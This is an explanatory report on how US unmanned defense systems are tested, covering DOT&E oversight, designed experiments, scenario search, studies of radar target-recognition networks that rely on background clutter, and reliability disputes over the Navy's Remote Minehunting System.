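# What designed experiments and scenario searches have found in tests of unmanned defense systems

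## How are unmanned systems tested, and what do designed experiments and scenario searches add?

An unmanned military system is an aircraft, boat, submersible or ground vehicle that operates with nobody on board, controlled either remotely or by its own software. Before the Pentagon buys such a system in quantity, engineers and then military crews test it, much as they would a crewed ship or a missile. The software makes testing harder because a program that steers a vehicle or labels objects in a sonar image can work well in one setting and badly in another that looks almost the same to a person, and no test budget covers every setting. Designed experiments and scenario searches are two ways of choosing which settings to try.

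### Test stages and verdicts

American defense testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a design works and meets its specification, and repair what breaks. The program office and its contractors do most of this work in laboratories, in simulation and on instrumented ranges. The Department of Defense's December 2024 instruction on operational testing (DoD, 2024) makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for approving the developmental test strategies of the largest programs that the under secretary's office oversees.

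*Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users. Each service has its own agency to run these tests: the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. The typical users of an unmanned system are the people who launch, monitor, recover and repair it, so an operational test covers them as well as the machine. The contractor's employees may not help conduct the test of a major program, except in jobs that the Pentagon plans for them to do when the system is deployed in combat.

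An agency may run an early operational test, called an operational assessment, while a system is still in development. The formal test is the initial operational test and evaluation (IOT&E), which Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires a major weapon program to complete before it goes beyond low-rate production. An assessment based only on computer modeling or simulation does not count. Scenario search takes place in simulation, so its results can shape an operational test but cannot replace one.

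The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983, judges these tests. DOT&E can report its views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval, and the law bars it from responsibility for developmental testing, which keeps it from evaluating work it directed. Operational testing of a major program cannot start until DOT&E has approved in writing the adequacy of the plans, including their funding. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), reviewers look for data that can support a credible evaluation, coverage of the operating environment and its threats, validated simulations, test articles that represent the production model, and enough funding. The office approved 87 individual test plans that year. It rejected one test plan and one longer-range master plan, both because the programs lacked the resources to check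 their simulations against reality.

DOT&E oversees only the systems on its oversight list, which held 173 in September 2025. It selected them for their cost, their military importance or interest from Congress and the Pentagon. According to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a Defense Acquisition University guide, the military service approves the test strategy for programs not on the list. A small unmanned vehicle may therefore go into use without a DOT&E evaluation.

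After a test, DOT&E reports whether the test was adequate, meaning that it provided enough evidence to judge the system. It also reports whether the system is operationally effective, or able to do its mission, and whether it is operationally suitable, which covers such matters as reliability, availability, safety and training. A system can be found ineffective or unsuitable after an adequate test, and an inadequate test can leave those questions open. Of the 26 evaluations whose testing DOT&E graded in fiscal 2025, it found the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. It judged 4 of 11 systems effective and 3 of 13 suitable, compared with 53 percent effective and 48 percent suitable over the previous nine years. These figures cover weapons of every kind, and 11 or 13 graded systems in a year are too few to show a trend.

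In 10 of its 28 system reports that year, DOT&E did not have enough data from early tests to judge effectiveness, suitability or survivability, so it commented on progress instead. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited the depth and breadth of DOT&E's oversight, and that officers had taken on programs outside their expertise.

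### A designed experiment in eight runs

DOT&E's *Guidance on the use of Design of Experiments* (2010) defines a designed experiment as a test planned specifically to determine the effect of one or more factors on one or more measured responses. A factor is a condition that testers vary, its levels are the values they set it to, and a response is what they measure in each trial, or run.

Suppose a small undersea vehicle hunts mines with sonar, and its testers think three conditions matter: water depth, seabed type and mine type. They choose two levels of each, which makes eight combinations (2 × 2 × 2). The water is shallow or deep, the seabed is sand or rock, and the target is either a moored mine, which floats on a cable, or a bottom mine, which lies on the seabed. The testers record the distance in meters at which the vehicle first detects the mine, because a distance gives more information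 per run than "found" or "missed". The figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Depth | Seabed | Mine | Detection distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Sand | Moored | 82 |
| Shallow | Sand | Bottom | 78 |
| Shallow | Rock | Moored | 74 |
| Shallow | Rock | Bottom | 66 |
| Deep | Sand | Moored | 80 |
| Deep | Sand | Bottom | 72 |
| Deep | Rock | Moored | 44 |
| Deep | Rock | Bottom | 36 |

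The four shallow runs average 75 meters and the four deep runs average 58, so deep water reduces the average by 17 meters. Sand, rock and both kinds of mine appear equally often in the shallow and deep runs, so none of them can account for the difference. Regrouping the same eight runs gives the effects of the seabed (78 meters on sand, 55 on rock) and the mine (70 meters for moored, 63 for bottom). Changing one condition at a time from a fixed setting would take sixteen runs to compare four results with four for each factor.

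They would also miss the most useful fact in the table, which is that depth matters much more on rock than on sand. On sand, the average falls from 80 meters in shallow water to 76 in deep water, a loss of 4. On rock, it falls from 70 to 40, a loss of 30. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The 17-meter figure averages the two losses, so it is far from the loss on either seabed. A team that tested deep water only over sand would have concluded that depth hardly mattered.

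Suppose the requirement is a detection distance of 60 meters. The average of all eight runs is 66.5 meters, so the vehicle passes, even though it detects mines at only 40 meters over deep rock. DOT&E's *FY 2015 Annual Report* (2016) argues that tests should instead show how performance changes from one condition to another, because an average hides the differences and users need to know "under what conditions the system is effective and when it is not." J. Michael Gilmore, the director at the time, had seen a system that evaluators described as 50 percent effective after it scored 100 percent in one set of conditions and 0 percent in another.

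Such interactions occur in real tests. The Multi-Spectral Targeting System is a sensor that lets helicopters aim Hellfire missiles at small, fast boats. DOT&E analyzed the sensor's operational test with logistic regression, a statistical model for outcomes such as hit or miss, and found a significant interaction between two factors, which its summary does not name. Performance in one scenario was well below the required value, which suggested that the system's algorithm needed improvement.

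The pattern of runs matters as much as their number. DOT&E's *Flawed Application of Design of Experiments (DOE) to Operational Test and Evaluation* (2013), a memo to the Navy's test agency, gives the example of a guided rocket, the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System. Testers had fired every low-altitude shot at short range and every high-altitude shot at long range. Performance differed between the two groups, and no analysis could determine whether altitude or range was the main cause. A test of the mine hunters would have the same flaw if all the sandy sites were in shallow water and all the rocky ones in deep water. Testers also shuffle the order of runs where they can, because if the shallow runs all come first, a change in the weather may look like an effect of depth.

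Field conditions limit how closely testers can follow the pattern. They can choose a site and lay the targets, but they cannot control the current or make the water murky. DOT&E accepts that some factors are beyond control, but it objects when testers plan only to record a condition they could have set, because some levels may then never occur. Under one draft plan for an amphibious assault ship, testers would only have recorded the angle of an incoming threat, although the ship's guns are not symmetrical and the testers were steering the targets by remote control. In the test of a radar that tracks artillery shells, testers left some factors uncontrolled to keep the exercise realistic. DOT&E could still trace the loss of performance to range and to the shell's elevation, because the conditions happened to vary enough.

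Eight runs are also very few. From one pass through the table, the testers cannot know how much the distance would vary if they repeated the same run, so the 7-meter difference between mine types might be chance. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real. It depends on the number of runs, how noisy the response is, and the question being asked. A test can have ample power to show that the overall average is better than 60 meters but little power to show that depth matters more over rock. DOT&E therefore wants testers, in almost all cases, to calculate power for the effects of the factors instead of for one comparison between an average and a requirement.

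### Covering arrays and scenario search

Three conditions with two values each make eight combinations, but ten make 1,024. A covering array is a much shorter list of runs in which every pair of values from different conditions appears together at least once. Six runs are enough for the ten conditions, and four are enough for the mine hunter's three: shallow sand with a moored mine, shallow rock with a bottom mine, deep sand with a bottom mine, and deep rock with a moored mine.

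The short list includes a run over deep rock, so the testers would find the weak spot. They could not confidently explain it, because four runs cannot separate the effect of depth from an interaction between seabed and mine type. They may also miss a fault that appears only when three particular values coincide. Covering arrays suit software, where a particular pair of settings often triggers a fault and the first task is to find it. They are a form of combinatorial testing, which DoD (2024), a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists among the techniques operational testers should use, because AI models take their logic from patterns in training data and often depend on operating conditions in ways that are hard to anticipate. The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning or generative AI, for which the Pentagon considers its test procedures immature.

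In a scenario search, an algorithm chooses the runs as it goes. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018), a University of Maryland dissertation, describes such a system for undersea vehicles. A user defines a mission and how to score it, a simulator runs a batch of scenarios, and the algorithm uses the scores to pick the next batch. In the simplest example, a vehicle must reach a goal and then return to a recovery point, and only the position of one obstacle varies. There are four classes of outcome, called performance modes: the vehicle reaches both points, only the goal, only the recovery point, or neither. The search concentrates its runs at performance boundaries, where a small shift of the obstacle changes the mode. It produces boundary pairs, each made up of two nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes, and ranks them by how close they are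 to the boundary.

A boundary pair gives an engineer a specific problem to work on, such as a vehicle that returned when an obstacle was in one position but not when it was slightly farther north. It doesn't show how often the vehicle fails. A search algorithm looks for failures and will find far more of them than a vehicle would meet in service, so the share of failures among its runs is not a failure rate. The simulator may also be accurate in some conditions and wrong in others, a point DOT&E has made about military simulations generally. Unlike a search, a designed experiment with enough runs can estimate how much a condition changes performance and how uncertain that estimate is. But it estimates effects only for the factors and levels that people thought to include. A covering array ensures that testers have tried every pair of listed values, but it gives little information about the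 size of any effect. Testers can use the methods in sequence, with a search in simulation suggesting which conditions to test in the limited time available on the water.

Readers often can't tell from public reports which method produced a result, because many reports give a verdict and a few findings without describing how testers chose the conditions. The fuller account may be in a classified or controlled document. DOT&E still advocates designed experiments in its fiscal 2025 report, but its summary figures sort tests by adequacy and outcome, not by method. Its approval of a test plan is weak evidence that testers ran a full designed experiment, because the office can be satisfied with a plan's realism, threats and funding even when the test range or a shortage of vehicles prevents the full set of runs. Unless a report names the factors and their levels, it is safer to conclude only that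 a published failure happened at least once under the conditions described, and to treat its cause and frequency as unknown.

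## What has changing the test conditions shown about automatic target recognition?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects targets in radar, sonar or camera data and labels them by type. Its developers usually report accuracy, the share of images it labels correctly. Accuracy depends on how closely the test images resemble those used to build the software. An experiment that deliberately varies this resemblance can measure how much accuracy falls as the images become less alike.

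Much of the published work uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines many echoes received by a moving aircraft into an image detailed enough to show a single vehicle. SAR works at night and through cloud, but its images look little like photographs. A truck appears as a cluster of bright points beside a dark shadow, surrounded by clutter, the speckled echo of the ground. The bright points shift with the radar's viewing angle, so one truck can produce many different images.

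### The MSTAR program

In the 1990s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) program to build and test software that identifies ground vehicles in SAR images. The program tested its software under extended operating conditions, which differ from those in the data that developers started with. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) describes the main factors that vary. The radar can view a vehicle from any side and at different downward angles, called depression angles. It can also look ahead of or behind the aircraft instead of straight out to the side. A tank can turn its turret or carry extra equipment, and two tanks of the same type can differ. Trees or buildings can hide part of a vehicle, or their echoes can overlap it in the image, an effect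 called layover.

Keydel and colleagues favored software that predicts a target's radar image from a model, because it can make a new prediction for each situation. They argued that software that compares an image with a library of measured examples works only in the situations the library contains. The same argument applies to modern neural networks, which also learn from measured examples, and the results below largely support it for changes in viewing angle and scene.

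Worrell, Parker and Bryant reported early on that images of some vehicle types varied so much between variants that recognition became difficult. Ross and Mossing (1999), looking back on the program's evaluations, stressed that test data should be independent of training data. If the test images are nearly copies of the training images, a high score may reflect memorization more than recognition.

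Ross and four colleagues published standard experiments for the program's public images in 1998, and researchers still use them. In the basic experiment, called the standard operating condition, software trains on 3,671 images of ten military vehicles taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees, then labels 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks now label about 99 percent correctly, but the angle changes by only two degrees, and most of the public images come from a single grassy site.

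*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have built more than 50 other experiments from the same images, including tests of changes in angle, vehicle version, noise and obscuration. The data limit what those experiments can establish. Most public images were taken at 15 or 17 degrees, and some vehicles are missing at the steeper angles. Many researchers simulate obscuration by setting part of an image to zero, which does not look like a real tree or building in front of a vehicle. And because the ground hardly changes, researchers cannot use the public images to measure how much performance would drop in a town or a forest.

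### Networks that recognized the ground

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), a single-author preprint, found that a network can often identify MSTAR vehicles from the background alone. Shaya trained ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network that had already learned from ordinary photographs, on whole MSTAR images, and it averaged 99.1 percent accuracy over three training runs. Shaya then blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every 128 by 128 training and test image, which removed the vehicle and left only a border of grass 16 pixels wide. When trained again on these images, the network still named the right vehicle 73.3 percent of the time, against 10 percent for guessing. The blanked square was the same size for every vehicle, so it gave no clue to the vehicle's dimensions.

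A network could identify a vehicle from the grass around it because the ground echo differed slightly between vehicle types, and in the same way in the training and test images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, suggest that the height, density and moisture of the vegetation could produce such differences. The collection details that might settle this are not public. Vehicle type and background varied together, as altitude and range did in the guided-rocket test that DOT&E criticized, so a high score cannot show whether the network used the vehicle or the background.

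Shaya does not claim to have discovered that recognition methods can rely on the background in MSTAR images. In 2004 and 2005, Schumacher and two co-authors showed that several methods scored well on MSTAR by using ground that appeared in both the training and test images. In 2018, Heiligers and Huizing mapped which parts of an image most affected a network with 97.6 percent accuracy, and found that it relied on clutter (radar returns from the background) for six of the ten vehicles. The same year, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone and got more than 40 percent accuracy.

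Belloni and colleagues tested a network trained on whole images by erasing parts of the test images. Its accuracy fell from 98 percent to 33 percent when they removed the clutter and to 27 percent when they removed the target. Retraining experiments suggest that removing the clutter has a much smaller effect. When Shaya trained ConvNeXt on only the square around the vehicle, it scored 98.5 percent. A network that has never seen a blank background may fail partly because the blank area is unfamiliar, so erasing clutter after training can exaggerate how much the network needs it. Retraining avoids that problem, but it measures how much information a region contains rather than how much of it a given network uses.

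Li and colleagues estimated use more directly with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are three regions of the image: target, shadow and clutter. The researchers replaced regions with faint noise and recorded the score *v* that the network gave to the correct vehicle for each combination that remained. The contribution of clutter (C), alongside the target (T) and shadow (S), is a weighted average of how much it adds in every possible company:

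φ(C) = ⅓[v(C) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(T,C) − v(T)] + ⅙[v(S,C) − v(S)] + ⅓[v(T,S,C) − v(T,S)]

The weights are averages over all six orders in which the regions could be added back to the image. Across eight networks with test accuracies of 93 to 98 percent, clutter supplied 27 to 50 percent of the total contribution. The network with the largest clutter share, a small ConvNeXt, was also the most accurate at 98.2 percent, but the network with the smallest share scored 97.2 percent. Standard accuracy therefore reveals little about how much a network depends on clutter.

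Li and colleagues also tested one cause of the networks' reliance on clutter. In MSTAR, the ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness differs between vehicles and follows nearly the same pattern in training and test images. When they randomly rescaled the clutter so that this ratio fell in the same narrow range for every vehicle, clutter contributed less to the networks' decisions. This confirms that brightness was part of the cue, but the larger networks still used the clutter's texture.

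Relying on background clutter does not hurt a network's accuracy when the test ground matches the training ground, but accuracy drops when the two differ. According to Shaya's review, Geng and colleagues saw accuracy fall to between 50 and 60 percent after swapping the clutter in MSTAR test images. It is less clear whether hiding the background during training helps. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, report that networks trained on the target alone did significantly better than networks trained on whole images. Shaya's ConvNeXt, however, did slightly worse on MSTAR's standard test when trained on the target alone (98.5 percent against 99.1). The choice of network may matter, and there is little room to see an improvement on a test where 99 percent is routine.

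### Newer radar images

ATRNet-STAR, a dataset that Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology released in 2025, deliberately varies more conditions. A drone carrying two radar antennas imaged 40 types of civilian car, bus and truck in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The radar used two frequency bands, X and Ku, and four polarizations (combinations of the directions in which the radio waves vibrate when sent and received). The dataset has 194,324 images, but each view appears in two coordinate systems, so about 97,000 are distinct.

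Liu and colleagues trained and tested ten recognition methods in a matched setting, with a random 70 percent of the images for training and the rest for testing, and in mismatched settings that each change one condition. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of ConvNeXt, SARATR-X and the best of the ten methods. The same laboratory pretrained SARATR-X on about 180,000 radar images. Guessing would score 2.5 percent.

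| Trained on | Tested on | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 70% of images | The other 30% | 96.0 | 96.4 | 96.4 |
| X band | Ku band | 88.4 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| One polarization | The other three | 83.1 | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| 15° depression | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1 | 39.9 | 43.1 |
| Vehicle seen from 0–60° | 60–360° | 21.1 | 26.4 | 29.0 |
| Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 16.5 | 19.5 | 33.6 |

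The best networks lost seven points of accuracy when tested on a new radar band and twelve on new polarizations. They lost most of their accuracy when the viewing angle or the kind of scene was new. The mismatched settings also had fewer training images than the matched one, but the smaller sets could explain only a small part of each loss. Networks trained on between 22,000 and 25,000 images for both the polarization and depression-angle tests, yet ConvNeXt scored 83 percent on the polarization test and 43 percent on the depression-angle test.

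Another reason the polarization test is probably easy is that the radar records every view in all four polarizations, so a network tested on a new polarization has usually seen the same vehicle from the same angle on the same patch of ground. The matched test has a similar weakness, because a random split can put one polarization of a view in the training set and another in the test set. Shaya also warns that images of a vehicle from neighboring directions are near-duplicates. The matched score of 96 percent is therefore probably too high an estimate of performance on new images, even under familiar conditions. This is the independence problem that Ross and Mossing raised.

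Accuracy in the matched test was also a poor predictor of which method would do best when conditions changed. The vision transformer, an image network that compares patches across the whole picture, came last of the ten methods in the matched test, with 76.4 percent accuracy, but first when the viewing direction changed. HDANet, whose training includes separating the vehicle from its background, ranked fifth in the matched test and first when the scene changed. The laboratory that built ATRNet-STAR also developed HDANet and SARATR-X, so independent tests of these rankings would be useful.

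Accuracy varied unevenly with viewing direction. ConvNeXt trained on vehicles seen from 0 to 60 degrees scored 36.6 percent on views from 300 to 360 degrees and 26.2 percent on views from 60 to 120 degrees, the two ranges next to its training views. It scored 10.6 percent on views from 240 to 300 degrees. Accuracy was higher, at 19.9 percent, on views from 180 to 240 degrees, which show the opposite end of the vehicle, perhaps because many vehicles are roughly symmetrical.

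Software that must find vehicles as well as identify them also performed worse when the scene changed. Liu and colleagues scored these detectors by average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more targets with fewer false alarms. The score fell from 95.5 to 20.4 for SARATR-X and from 90.9 to 37.2 for DiffDet4SAR, both their own methods.

Shaya repeated the masking experiment on this dataset. In the matched setting, ConvNeXt, trained on a smaller set than Liu and colleagues used, scored 90.8 percent on whole images and 63.3 percent with the vehicle removed. More varied scenes had not eliminated the background shortcut, because each scene still appeared in both the training and the test images. A network given only the position of the blank square scored 5.2 percent, so the vehicle's position in the image provided very little information.

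Shaya then trained the network on sandstone and bare soil and tested it in the city, the factory and the woodland:

| What the network saw | Held-out images from the training scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| 80-pixel square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Everything outside the square | 75.6% | 6.9% |

The network could identify vehicles well from the background in the scenes it had learned, but hardly at all elsewhere. Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points. Even with the background hidden, though, accuracy fell 64 points when the scene changed, so most of the failure has some other cause. One possible cause is that the vehicle's own echo changes with the scene. Liu and colleagues report that buildings and roadside trees block part of the signal in the factory images, while nearby trees add echoes in the woodland.

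The 80-pixel square also contains a good deal of ground, since a typical vehicle in this dataset fills a box about 45 pixels on a side, roughly a third of the square's area. The 8-point gain may therefore understate the harm that clutter does. The training data are also flawed, because all 40 vehicle types appear on sandstone but only 11 on bare soil. The other 29 appear on only one kind of ground, so the network had little chance to learn that the ground is irrelevant.

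Pretraining on radar images did not prevent the loss of accuracy in new scenes. In Shaya's tests on new scenes, SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar images, scored 16.8 percent and ConvNeXt 22.8 percent, while Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X ahead, 19.5 to 16.5. Differences in training can evidently reverse the order of the two networks. In both studies, both networks scored far below their matched accuracy. With the vehicle removed from the images, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent on the matched ATRNet-STAR test, in both cases 4 to 6 points above ConvNeXt, although the two networks were about equal on whole images.

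### Viewing angle and gaps in the library

Each setting in ATRNet-STAR's published benchmark changes one condition, so the benchmark cannot show how conditions combine. Shaya's study of depression angle comes closer to a designed experiment. Shaya trained ConvNeXt on each of the 14 combinations of one, two or three of the four angles, and tested it at every angle left out. Every training set had 230 images per vehicle type, so a difference between two results reflects the choice of angles and not the amount of data.

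The table shows accuracy in percent for networks that trained at a single angle.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | – | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | – | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | – |

Accuracy was between 83 and 89 percent at the training angle. Over all 14 combinations, it averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees away and 26 percent at 45. Adding training angles did not help. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent when tested at 45 degrees, and one trained at both 30 and 60 scored 71.3. Training at 15 and 30 reduced the score to 63.9 because half the images then came from an angle farther from the test angle.

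Shaya concludes that accuracy depends largely on the gap between training and test angles, but the average for each gap hides differences between test angles. At a 15-degree gap, networks scored between 50 and 73 percent when the test angle was 15, 30 or 45 degrees. When it was 60 degrees, they scored only 37 to 42 percent, about the average for a 30-degree gap. A test plan with few steep angles would therefore overstate accuracy. Shaya suggests that the drop occurs because shadows, layover and the brightest reflecting parts of a vehicle change fastest at steep angles, but did not test this explanation.

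More training data seems to help when the gap between training and test angles is small, but not when it is large. Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt at 15 degrees on more than 22,000 images, against about 8,300 in Shaya's experiment. Their network scored 63.2 percent at 30 degrees, nearly 9 points better than Shaya's, but 21.3 percent at 60 degrees, where Shaya's scored 22.4. The comparison is rough because the studies did not use identical test images. It also doesn't cover gaps under 15 degrees, such as MSTAR's two-degree difference, because ATRNet-STAR has no smaller steps.

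A military library of reference images is more likely to lack a few vehicles at some angles than to have the same gap for every vehicle. Shaya imitated this by training a network on images at two angles, A and B, but withholding ten of the 40 vehicle types at B. The network then had to identify all 40 at B. For the withheld vehicles, accuracy was lower than when the network had trained at A alone. With A at 15 degrees, it fell from 41.0 to 28.7 percent when B was 45 degrees and from 22.4 to 9.0 percent when B was 60. With A at 30 and B at 45, the loss was only about 2 points.

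At the 45-degree gap, the network labeled 89.5 percent of the withheld vehicles' images as one of the 30 vehicles it had seen at B. Random guessing would have done so 75 percent of the time, because the 30 make up that share of the possible answers. The network had apparently learned that images with the look of angle B show one of those 30 vehicles. It identified the 30 themselves with 69 percent accuracy, so a tester who checked only those vehicles would have missed the fault.

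Shaya describes the errors as confident misidentifications, but the published figures show only which vehicle the network chose. It had to choose one of 40 because it had no "unknown" option. It is therefore unclear how sure the network was or whether a rule for rejecting doubtful images would have caught the errors. As a simpler safeguard, Shaya proposes that software compare the radar's angle, which the operator knows, with that of the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle and send the case to an analyst when the difference is large.

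### Predicting a drop before it happens

Tests of this kind need labeled images from the new conditions, which a unit moving to a new region may not have. Combinatorial coverage is an attempt to estimate the risk from the data alone. It borrows from covering arrays the idea of counting combinations of values. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a measure that compares two datasets, and *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) gives its formula. The coverage gap is the fraction of distinct value combinations in the data from the new setting that are missing from the training data.

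The main published example is a program that recognizes airplanes in overhead photographs. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes moving the program from Southern California, with about 22,000 images, to Northern California, with about 10,000. The researchers recorded 12 properties of each image: the average and variance of its red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness values. They divided each property into three ranges and paired every range with the label "plane" or "no plane", making 72 combinations (12 × 3 × 2). The southern images contained 60 of these combinations, and the northern images contained 67.

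Eight of the 67 northern combinations (12 percent) were missing from the south, while only one of the 60 southern combinations (2 percent) was missing from the north. All eight combinations missing from the south involved images with planes. Four of them were planes in images from the lowest range of red, green, blue or brightness, so the southern training set had no planes in such dark images.

Based on the measure, a program trained in the south was expected to have more trouble in the north than the reverse, and it did. The southern program scored about 93 percent on northern images, short of the 98 percent the researchers wanted. In a talk, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) reported no drop when a program trained in the north moved south. This evidence is thin because the researchers began with a known drop and then looked for a measure that matched it. Two regions also allow only one comparison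 of direction, which chance alone would match half the time. A 12 percent gap does not translate into any particular loss of accuracy.

The measure did help to choose new training images. Cody and colleagues added 157 northern images containing missing combinations, this time of five values, to the southern set, and accuracy rose to 97 percent. Adding 157 random northern images raised it to 95 percent. Choosing 146 images by a rule that also considered the labels gave 96 percent, against 95 percent for a random choice. Retraining the network's last image-processing layer on 80 percent of the northern images, about 8,000, gave 98 percent, so the small chosen sets did almost as well as thousands of images. But they beat random choice by only 1 or 2 points, and without repeated training runs it is hard to tell how much of that was luck.

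In a later experiment, Lanus, Lee and Freeman trained a program on images from RarePlanes, a set of satellite images of aircraft, withholding some according to one of five conditions: biome (the type of natural landscape), hour of day, image resolution, season, and how far the satellite looked from straight down. They used logistic regression to test whether the program performed worse on the values it had not seen. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the condition had no effect. For recall, the share of real aircraft that the program found, it was 0.0007 for biome, 0.0011 for hour, 0.024 for resolution, 0.038 for season and 0.24 for viewing angle.

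Biome and hour gave similarly small p-values for precision, the share of the program's detections that were real aircraft. Testing five conditions on several measures will occasionally produce a small p-value by chance, and only the results for biome and hour remain significant after a strict correction for this. The evidence for resolution and season is weaker. The result for viewing angle does not show that angle is harmless, and it does not apply to radar, where the bright points in the image change with direction. The p-values also don't measure how many aircraft the program would miss.

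A more basic limit of coverage is that people choose which properties to count. Averages of color and brightness could reveal a lack of planes in dark images, but they would miss a new type of aircraft with familiar coloring. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, a 2023 paper that proposes an improved version, reports that the usefulness of such measures has varied greatly between datasets. Testers can use coverage gaps to decide where to collect images first, but they still have to measure accuracy there.

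### Research images and fielded systems

All of these numbers come from research datasets, not from recognition programs in military service. The MSTAR images show military vehicles set out to be imaged, ATRNet-STAR shows civilian vehicles parked well apart, and the airplane studies use overhead photographs. A fielded program's error rate could be lower, because it may have a much larger library and may reject doubtful images or pass them to an analyst. The rate could also be higher, because the program will encounter camouflage, decoys and crowded vehicle parks, which none of these datasets was built to include.

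The studies also contain no sonar data. Software that looks for mines in sonar images could learn a similar shortcut from the seabed in the background if its training mines lay mostly on one kind of bottom. The radar results are a reason to test for that, but they cannot show how much performance would drop between sand and rock. A test of a complete system might not show this either. In trials of the Navy's Knifefish, an undersea vehicle that hunts mines with sonar, a missed mine could result from the route, the sensor, the software or the crew. To isolate the software, testers would have to run it on recorded sonar images of known mines on each type of seabed and report how many it found on each.

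## What did operational tests of unmanned mine-clearing craft find?

Since 1993 the US Navy has been trying to move mine clearance from crewed minesweepers to unmanned craft, so that sailors can stay out of minefields. Two of the craft it has tested, the Remote Minehunting System and Knifefish, search for mines with sonar. A third, the Unmanned Influence Sweep System, makes mines explode by imitating a passing ship. Its boat can also tow a sonar, the AN/AQS-20C. The Navy intended all of these systems for the mine countermeasures mission package, a kit for the Littoral Combat Ship, which is a small, fast warship for coastal waters. The package also includes two helicopter systems: a laser that finds mines near the surface and a device that destroys mines.

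DOT&E's public reports on these craft describe the test sites, the targets and the equipment that broke. They do not list the test factors and levels, and the detection rates are classified or unpublished. Readers can therefore learn more about reliability and the conditions that testers left out than about how well the craft find mines.

### The Remote Minehunting System

The Remote Minehunting System is a diesel-powered vehicle that travels mostly submerged and tows the AN/AQS-20A sonar. Sailors control it by radio from the ship. When it returns, they review the recorded sonar data and mark the contacts that look like mines.

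The Navy suspended the initial operational test of its Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS) in June 2007. After more trials in the summer of 2008, it judged the system too unreliable for a second attempt that September and ran an operational assessment instead. DOT&E's *AN/WLD-1(V)1 Remote Mine-hunting System (RMS)* gives preliminary results that depended heavily on where the vehicle was working. A proficient crew could detect and classify moored mines in deep water. It could also detect mines in shallower water if the seabed was smooth and had few objects that a sonar operator might mistake for mines. The system was less capable elsewhere. DOT&E did not publish the size of these differences, which a designed experiment could have estimated.

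For the next seven years the main dispute was about reliability. In 2010 the program's rising costs triggered a Nunn-McCurdy review, in which the Pentagon must justify continuing a program that is far over budget. The program survived, with a plan to make the vehicle more reliable. The Navy measured progress by the mean time between operational mission failures, which is the hours the vehicle operated divided by the number of failures serious enough to stop a mission. The requirement was 75 hours. The table gives the Navy's and DOT&E's figures in hours, from DOT&E's fiscal 2015 report.

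| Vehicle version | Navy | DOT&E |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0, before the improvements | 44.4 | 21.8 |
| 4.2, tests in late 2013 | 192.5 | 31.3 |
| 6.0, tests in 2014 and 2015 | 39 (partial data) | 22.7 (all data) |

The contractor, Lockheed Martin, ran the vehicle in the water for 438 hours in early 2013 to validate the improvements, and by June the Navy claimed 213.7 hours between failures. DOT&E objected that the contractor had worked from shore in benign conditions, without the strain of a ship's launch and recovery gear. The scoring was also lenient. The Navy counted as operating time the hours analysts spent on the data after a mission, when the vehicle was not running. It did not require a realistic load, allowed extra maintenance if the crew finished within two hours, and left out several critical failures that would have counted in an operational test. DOT&E concluded that the contractor's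 reliability figure was "artificially inflated by at least a factor of two."

A Navy spokesman, Lt. Rob Myers, told Defense Daily that the program was "testing, learning and fixing," as the acquisition process permits before a system reaches the fleet. That fairly describes developmental testing, but it does not answer the objection to the Navy's reliability calculation. By the end of 2013, the Navy's estimate of the average time between failures was 192.5 hours, about six times DOT&E's estimate of 31.3 hours from the same tests. DOT&E's count was not especially strict, because it included only failures that the ship's crew could not fully repair. If failures occur at a constant rate, the chance of a vehicle working for 24 hours without one is 88 percent at the Navy's estimate, 73 percent at the required 75 hours, and 46 percent at DOT&E's estimate.

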